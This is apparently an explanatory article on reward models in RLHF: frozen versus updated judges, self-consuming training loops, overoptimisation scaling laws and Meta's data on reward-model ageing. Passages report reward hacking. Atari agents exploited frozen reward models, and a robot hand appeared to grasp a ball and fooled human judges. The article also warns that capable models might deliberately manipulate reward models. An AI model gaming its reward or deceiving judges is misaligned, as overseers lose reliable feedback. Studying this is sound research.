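The next experiment ran the loop on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The image generator started from 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds a classifier, acting as the verifier, kept the 10% of generated images for each digit that looked most real. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better, and a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. The strongest verifier was trained on those same 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator started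 with. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator's performance plateaued earlier or declined.

The third experiment used a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. After fine-tuning on an eighth of the training set, the model wrote summaries for the training articles. The eighth with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written summary, became its next training data. Over 15 rounds, the score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while without filtering it hovered around its starting value. This is limited evidence about reward models, because ROUGE-1 was calculated using a human-written summary for every article, and a reward model has no such reference for a new response. The test also used ROUGE-1, so it couldn't have detected summaries that gained word overlap while becoming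 worse to read.

The shrinking factor $\rho^{2k}$ describes how the policy's initial knowledge fades, rather than how human preference data does. The original data in this setup trained the generator, whereas a frozen reward model corresponds to the verifier. The pull of $\theta_c$ is as strong in round fifty as in round one. If a reward model learned a mistake from its 10,000 human comparisons, the mistake persists, and each round brings the policy closer to it.

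The comparison with reward models is imperfect, and the difference makes matters worse. The verifier in the theorem rejects points that are too far from its centre in any direction. Yi and colleagues also analyse a one-sided verifier, which rejects numbers below some limit and accepts everything above it, and in that case the estimate grows without limit. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores is more like the one-sided verifier, because there is no length beyond which its scores start to fall. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that regression has a single correct answer, whereas natural language may have no single "true model".

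### A model that judges itself

Self-rewarding methods remove the outside judge and let the policy grade its own responses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give the first finite-sample guarantees for repeating this over many rounds. They define the reward as the policy's own log-probability:

$$r_t(y|x) = \ln \pi_t(y|x)$$

A response gets a high reward if the policy was already likely to write it. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as reference, gives the exact update

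$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the three-response example, A rises from 70% to 85%, then 97%, then 99.9% over three rounds. C disappears almost at once, which is good, but B, the response people liked best, disappears as well.

To track this process, Fu and colleagues use a quantity they call the policy condition number, $\kappa_t$. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the policy's most likely response. It falls from 1.43 to 1.17 and then 1.03 in the example, and can't go below 1. Their main theorem bounds how often the final policy is still unsure of itself. Up to logarithmic factors, after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each,

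$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left( \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\; s^{-(T-1)/2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} \right), \qquad s = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

where $y_T^*$ is the final policy's most likely response, $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives its own top response, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The starting policy enters through $\kappa_0$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each further round divides that term by about 3.3, so the dependence on the starting policy decays exponentially.

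The theorem doesn't establish that training will correct a badly aligned starting model. The probability on the left measures the policy's confidence in its own top response, and human preferences appear nowhere in the formula. The starting policy's lack of confidence fades, but its ranking of responses remains, because raising probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order. Under exact training, the final policy's top response to every prompt is therefore the same as the starting policy's. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and describe a later stage of efficient statistical learning. But the reward in that later stage is still the policy's own log-probability, so human preferences have no more influence than before.

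Self-judging can still be useful. If a model gives the right answer to a mathematics problem 60% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, sharpening makes it right nearly every time. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But when the model's most common answer is wrong, sharpening makes it give that answer nearly every time. Self-judging is probably a bad fit for matters of taste, since the most likely response to an open-ended request is often bland.

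The theorem also requires $c$ to be reasonably large, but it is small for long responses. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each step, a 200-token response has a probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. The bound is then above 1, and so uninformative, unless each round uses more than a billion samples. Fu and colleagues extend the result to linear softmax models, a simple class whose probabilities depend on a fixed set of features, and leave full Transformers as an open problem. In addition, many practical systems prompt the model to grade a written response, and this grade may disagree with the log-probability the model assigns to that response.

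### Mixing original data back in

Image generators such as Midjourney show users four pictures for each prompt, and the pictures users pick end up in datasets for training later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this setting. In its loop, the model produces $K$ candidates, a judge picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The loop involves no reward model, and the generator never receives the scores.

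Even so, the loop maximises the reward. When $K$ is large, $t$ rounds of picking and imitating give the same result as one round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, the accumulation that also occurs with a moving reference. For any $K$ of at least 2, each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution in round $t$ and $r_*$ is the highest score available. The average can stop rising only when every output has the same score, so the variance goes to zero. The limit is the starting distribution restricted to outputs with the top score. Everything else disappears, including outputs that the judge rated only slightly lower.

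Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 generated images in each of ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the proportions of the classes still became steadily more unequal. The classifier presumably had higher confidence on some classes than others, and the repeated rounds amplified the difference. A reward model that scores one style of answer slightly higher could cause the same loss of variety, even if nobody asked for that style.

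Original data counteracts this. In the mixed loop, a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution and the rest from the judge's picks:

$$p_{t+1} = \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_t^{\mathrm{picked}}$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if training starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value. If $\alpha$ is also greater than $(K-1)/K$, the KL divergence from the reference has an upper bound that holds for any number of rounds. With four candidates and 80% original data, that bound is about 1.39 nats. In their CIFAR-10 run with two-thirds real photographs, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

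Earlier work left open whether the mixed loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that it does above the same threshold. Each round multiplies the distance to a unique final distribution by at most $K(1-\alpha)$. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With four candidates ($K = 4$) and 80% original data ($\alpha = 0.8$), the factor is 0.8, so at most 11% of the distance remains after ten rounds. The final distribution depends on the reference data, $\alpha$ and the judges, but not on where training started.

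Zhao and colleagues also show that mixing in original data protects against small errors in the rewards. In the same case, changing every score by up to 0.1 can shift the probability of any set of outputs by at most 10 percentage points, however long the loop runs. Without original data, an arbitrarily small error can change the limit completely. If two responses score 2.00 and 1.99, the unmixed loop ends with only the first, but raising the second score by 0.02 would leave only the second. The loop approaches this limit very slowly, which makes the result less alarming. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the first response needs about 460 rounds to outnumber the second by 99 to 1.

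The proof requires more than 50% original data for two candidates, 75% for four and 94% for sixteen. Below these thresholds, it is unknown whether the loop with finitely many candidates always converges. Mixing may still work far below these thresholds. The CIFAR-10 run used two-thirds real data and kept one image in twenty. If each kept image came from a set of twenty candidates, the theorem would have required more than 95% real data.

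Mixing has a drawback that the stability results don't measure. The original data contains outputs but no human comparisons, so it can't correct the judge. It guarantees that each original response keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its original probability, and the judge controls the rest. In the opening table, fake citations still reach 37% when half the data is original. Raising the share to 80% keeps them to 4%, but the average human score then rises only from 0.28 at the start to 0.29, because mixing, like a fixed reference, also holds back B.

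### Judges who disagree

So far "the judge" has been a single set of scores, but a human preference dataset contains the choices of many people. Zhao and colleagues give each candidate a utility of $r(x) + \varepsilon(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ varies randomly with personal taste. With many candidates and no original data, the loop converges on the responses with the highest value of

$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x) + \varepsilon(x)}\big]$$

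Because the average is over exponentials, people with intense preferences count for more. Suppose everyone gives response X a utility of 1, while 90% give response Y a utility of 0 and the other 10% give it 4. Then $Q$ is 2.7 for X and 6.4 for Y, so the loop ends with only Y, although 90% of people prefer X.

That outcome depends on the model drawing tastes separately for each candidate, as if a different person had rated each one. If one person instead judges all the candidates in a set and a new person judges the next set, the same numbers lead to a policy that writes Y about 11% of the time, close to the minority's share. If developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to these people's pairwise choices and freeze it, the reward model will predict that X wins 66% of the time, and reusing it will drive Y to zero. The same ten people can therefore produce a policy that always writes Y, sometimes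 writes it or never does, depending on how the pipeline collects and combines their choices.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider the case where a fraction $\phi$ of the judges work against the users' interests, choosing by a different reward $\tilde r$ instead of the users' reward $r$. If $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ covary positively over the model's current outputs, the users' average reward keeps rising. If they covary negatively, it is no longer guaranteed to rise. If a frozen reward model does all the labelling, $\phi = 1$ and the condition becomes a round-by-round version of the covariance rule from the previous section.

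Their experiments show how much the pattern of errors matters. They reversed 20% of the preference labels on CIFAR-10, using simulated users who preferred some classes to others. When they picked the labels at random, the average reward rose a little and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs, and the model still produced a reasonable share of the favoured classes. When they picked the labels that would do the most damage, the model ended up producing mostly the least favoured classes. A reward model's errors aren't chosen to do damage, but they aren't random either, because it tends to make the same mistake on every response of the same kind. Its overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what the trained model will produce after many rounds.

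Wei and Zhang also mixed real photographs into the loop with the harmful labels. This moved the class proportions back towards those of the photographs, but not towards what the users preferred. This is expected, because the photographs contain no information about the users' preferences.

### Where language models break the assumptions

The results on curated data assume that the model can represent any distribution and that each round finds the exact optimum. Wei and Zhang list the second assumption as a limitation. Zhao and colleagues point out that their theorems carry over to models that respond to prompts, because the argument can be applied to each prompt separately. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward for confident medical answers may change how the model writes about law.

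The infinite-round limit is also a poor guide to what a pipeline will produce. Of all possible strings, the one a reward model scores highest is probably some odd text that the starting policy would almost never write. Suppose that text's log-probability is 500 nats below that of a good answer and its score is 2 points higher. Exact training would need 250 rounds at $\beta = 1$ to make the two equally likely, or 25 at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training would probably never make them equally likely, because the policy can't learn from a response it never samples. Instead, the policy moves towards overrated responses that it can reach by small steps from what it already writes, and the theorems don't identify those responses.

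The direction of movement is more likely than the speed to carry over from regression to language models. The pull towards a fixed judge doesn't depend on regression, but $\rho$, which sets the speed, does, and there is no obvious way to calculate it for a language model. NVIDIA ran three passes for Nemotron-4 340B. After that many, 51% of the starting distance to the judge would remain if $\rho$ were 0.8, and less than 3% if it were 0.3.

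## How fast does a frozen reward model fail in controlled experiments?

How fast a frozen reward model fails varies. In experiments that replace human judges with a larger reward model, the quality of the policy's responses rises, peaks and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. The peak comes later when the frozen reward model is larger, and it is higher when that model was trained on more comparisons. In the first experiments, with games and short texts, some frozen reward models failed badly, while others did as well as reward models that kept learning.

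### Early experiments, 2017 to 2019

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true reward. A judge compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model was trained on the comparisons. Normally, the judge kept receiving new clips as the agent improved. In one ablation, the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start of training. The judge in this ablation was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain the result.

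The agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the reward model far more about losing than about winning.

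A better-trained reward model can still fail once it is frozen. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained agents and reward models together on nine games, with 6,800 comparisons per run. They then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This agent never did significantly better than agents whose reward model kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Agents also found loopholes when the comparisons continued, but the judge could mark the new behaviour down once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

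This test is harsher on the reward model than most language-model pipelines are. A new agent trained from scratch may reach situations that the first agent never did, whereas a language-model policy usually continues from an earlier checkpoint.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared online and offline data collection using the language model GPT-2 and human judges. In the online version, they kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. They scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of the run. In the offline version, they trained the reward model only on comparisons of the original model's outputs.

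For summaries of Reddit posts, judges preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, online labelling made almost no difference. When both policies had 5,000 labels, the online one won 50% of comparisons on cheerfulness and 52% on description. Increasing the offline labels to 20,000 barely helped. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. Another possible reason is that cheerful text looks much the same whichever policy writes it, while a summarisation policy can develop new kinds of error.

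The same labelling company supplied the training labels and the final judgements, so the 71% partly measures how well each policy suited the habits of that company's labellers. All three papers also compare frozen and updated reward models mainly by the end result, which gives little evidence of how soon the frozen ones began to fail.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracking quality throughout a run would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model in place of people. This was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response with the higher score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of these comparisons and kept the rest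 for testing. They then optimised a policy against one of these frozen *proxy* reward models and tracked the policy's gold score. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and the standard deviation of gold scores to one.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output, and the KL divergence between the two is

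$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), and most RL runs had no KL penalty.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a response about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 responses the gold score was back up to 0.55, for a response about potholes. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two smooth curves:

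$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement fades.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. They chose the RL formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. That formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

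Because $d$ is a square root, it behaves much like ordinary distance when every round pushes the policy in the same direction, and successive steps roughly add up. In the three-response example with a moving reference, the square roots of the four rounds' KL steps sum to 1.63, while the square root of the policy's final KL divergence from the start is 1.64.

### Where the curves peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

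$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The best-of-n score falls back to its starting value at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The RL score takes longer to fall back, until about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

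Gao and colleagues present their fitted coefficients as graphs, so this example uses plausible round numbers instead. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses.

| KL from start (nats) | Responses to choose from | Average gold score | Rough agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
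| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 25% |

The last column comes from the slope of the curve. On the path that exact training follows, the gold score $h$ rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score $r$. If the variance of $r$ over the policy's responses stays about the same, this becomes

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_h$$

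where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores on current responses and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the gold score, here 1. If both scores also follow bell curves, the proxy and gold models agree on a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs. At the start the slope is 1, so the correlation is 0.71 and the agreement rate is 75%. At the peak the correlation is zero, so agreement is at chance.

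These rates are rough, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly and best-of-n only approximates the path of exact training. In the three-response example, agreement was still 67% when quality peaked. But the table shows agreement falling by 13 percentage points over the first nat of movement, while quality makes three quarters of its possible improvement. A team that checks the reward model only after quality falls will therefore notice the loss of agreement late.

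### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the RL runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because the RL peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a small change in $\beta$ moves it a long way. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the best gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n with the same $\alpha$, a 20% reduction in $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak only from 4 to 6.25 nats.

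They also found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and going over the same comparisons again hardly helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The reward models had an average loss of 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which processes as many comparisons as those four passes, brought the loss down to 0.655.

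Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They prove that in a simplified model, $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise the average gold score by at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold score and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The second term follows from the limited number of relevant responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and a share $p$ of them is relevant to the prompt. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the mean. In this model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so once the policy can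 pick the best relevant response in the data, moving the policy further gains nothing.

The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 nats. If the peak gold score were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the score by 12%.

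To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had them pick from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse in every case. The diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula.

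The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so it doesn't show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much. The researchers also selected or reweighted responses from the original model instead of training policies. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

### Counting distance instead of rounds

A "round" can mean ten training steps or ten thousand, with a strong KL penalty or none, so the number of rounds doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps meant about four times the divergence.

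Different runs also followed more similar patterns when measured by distance. When the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy moved less in the same number of steps and gained less from the optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, but counting steps would have made those runs look more different than they were.

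KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how far optimization has progressed. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. A policy can also diverge a lot through changes that don't affect the reward, such as switching between equally good phrasings, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the gold curves looked much more alike.

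The number of rounds does matter if someone refreshes the reward model between them. Suppose that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts with a new reward model that has the same coefficients as the first. Adding up $k$ copies of the RL curve gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

so refreshing adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a frozen reward model peaks at 1.36, and four refreshed rounds over the same distance would reach 3.24. This is a prediction, which Gao and colleagues derived but didn't test. They assumed that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. A refreshed reward model may push in a different direction from the old one, and then the distances would add up to less. With a frozen reward model and the same total distance, splitting the run into more rounds brings no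 such gain.

Refreshing doesn't change $\alpha$ in the formula, because it doesn't remove every kind of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Then half of any increase in the proxy score is real and half is noise that training has selected for, however far training goes. Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to $\alpha$. It makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore $\beta$, mostly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Comparisons of current outputs should help with those responses.

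### Unlimited labels from the first policy

It seems natural that enough comparisons of the first policy's responses would eventually produce a reward model that works everywhere. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this can fail even with unlimited labels. Let $L_t(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs that the policy writes in round $t$. Unlimited comparisons from the first policy lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_1$. Later training needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_t$, and by definition

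$$L_t(\theta^\circ) \ge L_t(\theta^*)$$

The two sides can differ when no parameter setting reproduces human judgement exactly. The best approximation then depends on which responses the reward model has to score. Statisticians call this covariate shift under model misspecification.

A simplified version of the earlier length example illustrates the condition. Suppose people care only about length and give a response of $x$ hundred words a score of $4x - x^2$, so that 200 words is ideal. The first policy writes responses of 50, 100 and 150 words, and most people prefer the longer one in every pair. If the reward model can only multiply length by some number, a positive number fits these preferences best and ranks every pair correctly. More labels on these pairs wouldn't change its sign, however many were collected. Training then lengthens the policy's responses to 250, 300 and 350 words.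 Most people now prefer the shorter response in every pair, so the reward model ranks every pair incorrectly.

If the reward model could also use the square of the length, the old comparisons would be enough. A large number of them would show how often people prefer 150 words to 100, and 100 to 50. The first preference is weaker, and the two rates together determine the whole formula, including the ideal length of 200 words. So the argument depends on how well the reward model can represent human judgement.

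Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a small artificial task. The true reward had many peaks and valleys over two dimensions, and the reward model was a neural network with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's outputs, but its agreement with the true reward fell quickly as the policy changed, and the policy improved at first and then got worse. A network that small was almost certain to fail in some such way. The inequality shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is for a reward model with billions of parameters.

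Experiments with larger models give some reasons to doubt that fixed preference data is the main problem. Aouad and colleagues took all their comparisons from one fixed policy, and the peak gold score kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, though at a slowing rate. Their bound also has no penalty for misspecification, because it lets the policy use the data directly, without a reward model of limited capacity. With unlimited comparisons, only the KL budget limits the improvement in that bound. However, their test responses came from the same policy as their training responses, so the experiment couldn't show what happens once training has changed the policy.

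Ackermann and colleagues also report a result that favours frozen reward models. In a summarisation task, they trained a policy on a frozen reward model with the usual fixed KL reference, and a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 59.6% of the time. When they continued training with the same reward model but moved the KL reference to the current policy, the figure rose to 67.5%. Evidently the reward model could still improve the policy when the fixed reference was holding it back. This was a single run, and their own method, which reweights the old comparisons, did better still.

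For human datasets of ten or forty thousand comparisons, having too few comparisons between outputs like the policy's current ones is probably a bigger problem than limits on what the reward model can represent. Both problems produce a reward model that does well on old pairs and badly on new ones, so they are hard to tell apart in practice. Larger reward models performed better in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but this fits either explanation, because a larger model can represent more and also tends to learn more from the same data.

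### Several rounds with a fixed preference model

Dong and colleagues built a complete training recipe around a fixed judge. They couldn't afford new human labels, so they trained the judge on a broad mixture of public preference datasets and used it to label the policy's new responses in each iteration. They trained two versions of the judge from Llama 3 8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a model that reads both responses and picks one. Each was right on 65% to 66% of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, and on at least 86% of the safety and reasoning pairs.

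Work by Dong and colleagues suggests that frozen judges do not always fail quickly. After several rounds with this fallible judge, they report strong results on three chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval-2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), as well as on HumanEval, which tests programming, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. They also cite an earlier project that trained a policy over repeated rounds with a much smaller judge, with 0.4 billion parameters, and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval-2.

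Language models, not people, graded the responses in these chat benchmarks, and HumanEval runs the code against tests. The results are good evidence that a frozen reward model can guide several rounds of useful training, especially if it was trained on varied data. They are weaker evidence that people would prefer the final policy, because the reward model and the graders may share biases. If both score confident, neatly formatted answers too highly, benchmark scores can keep rising after human approval levels off.

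### What a gold reward model can't show about people

These experiments treat the gold reward model's scores as correct by definition, so they can't show what happens when human judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. It fooled the human judges, so their labels rewarded the wrong behaviour.

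The gold and proxy models are also more alike than a reward model and a person. In the 2022 experiments, both used the GPT-3 architecture. If they share an error, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, so the curves may make frozen reward models look safer than they are. The gold model may also match human judgement less well far from the starting policy, so human ratings might peak earlier or later than the gold score. The general pattern of scores rising and then falling is more likely to hold for human judges than any particular distance in nats.

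People also disagree with one another. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four summaries or cheerful continuations, any two of them agreed only about 60% of the time. Aouad and colleagues imitated such disagreement by randomly reversing about a third of the labels, and the growth with dataset size kept roughly the same shape. But random noise averages out over many comparisons, unlike lasting differences between groups of people or habits that most annotators share.

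Finally, the policies in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought more capable models might one day do so, and warned that their curves could then stop holding. The 2022 policies had at most 6 billion parameters and predate ChatGPT, so today's policies are well outside the range in which anyone fitted the curves.

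## How fast does a reward model age against real annotators?

Records that Meta kept in late 2024 suggest that a reward model's agreement with human annotators can be close to chance (50%) within about a month. On the next batch of comparisons, 25 to 41 days later, Meta's reward models agreed with annotators on 56% to 62% of pairs from finished chats and 50% to 55% of pairs from live ones. Depending on how one reads the records, ageing lowered agreement by between zero and about 17 percentage points, and the rest of the shortfall has other causes.

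### Meta's pipeline

The records appear in *CharacterFlywheel*, in which Nie and colleagues describe the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, and each one supplied material for the next. Engineers sampled conversations from internal testers and the public, removed private, unsafe and near-duplicate material, and capped each character at 3% of the sample. Annotators then picked the more engaging reply from each pair.

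Annotators compared replies in two ways. In *static* annotation, they read a finished conversation and compared two possible final replies. In *interactive* annotation, they chatted with the character and compared two replies at every turn.

Engineers drew the replies from a pool of models, not just the deployed one, or prompted a model to rewrite a reply. They also filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on those features. This filtering may have made later batches harder for the reward model, because a preference for longer replies is the sort of simple pattern that tends to carry over from one batch to the next.

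The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model that starts from Llama 3.1 70B and trains on every batch so far. Meta used it to pick good replies for fine-tuning and then to score replies during reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy on later batches

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons. The models differed in the newest batch they had trained on. Each cell below gives the percentage of static pairs, then of interactive pairs, on which the reward model matched the annotators' choices.

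| Newest training batch | Tested on 23 Sept | Tested on 18 Oct | Tested on 18 Nov | Tested on 29 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept 2024 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 Oct 2024 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 Nov 2024 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 Dec 2024 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

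The September model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of static pairs from its own batch, but on only 57.2% of those from the October batch, 25 days later. Agreement was about as low on the November and December batches. On interactive pairs, which came from live chats, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance, and stayed there.

The October model also scored lower on later pairs, with 72.1% on its own static pairs, 55.7% on pairs from 31 days later and 55.5% on pairs from 72 days later. The November model did better on new data than the others, scoring 61.9% on static pairs and 54.6% on interactive pairs from the December batch. The December model, which had trained on all four batches, did about equally well on each.

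The September model's margin over chance on static pairs fell by two thirds in 25 days, from 22.5 points to 7.2, and then hardly changed for another 72 days, so the decay wasn't steady. Meta released a new version of the policy between successive batches, which could explain the first drop. Each version was trained afresh from Llama 3.1, so the late November policy may have been no further from September's than October's was. That could explain why the margin stopped falling.

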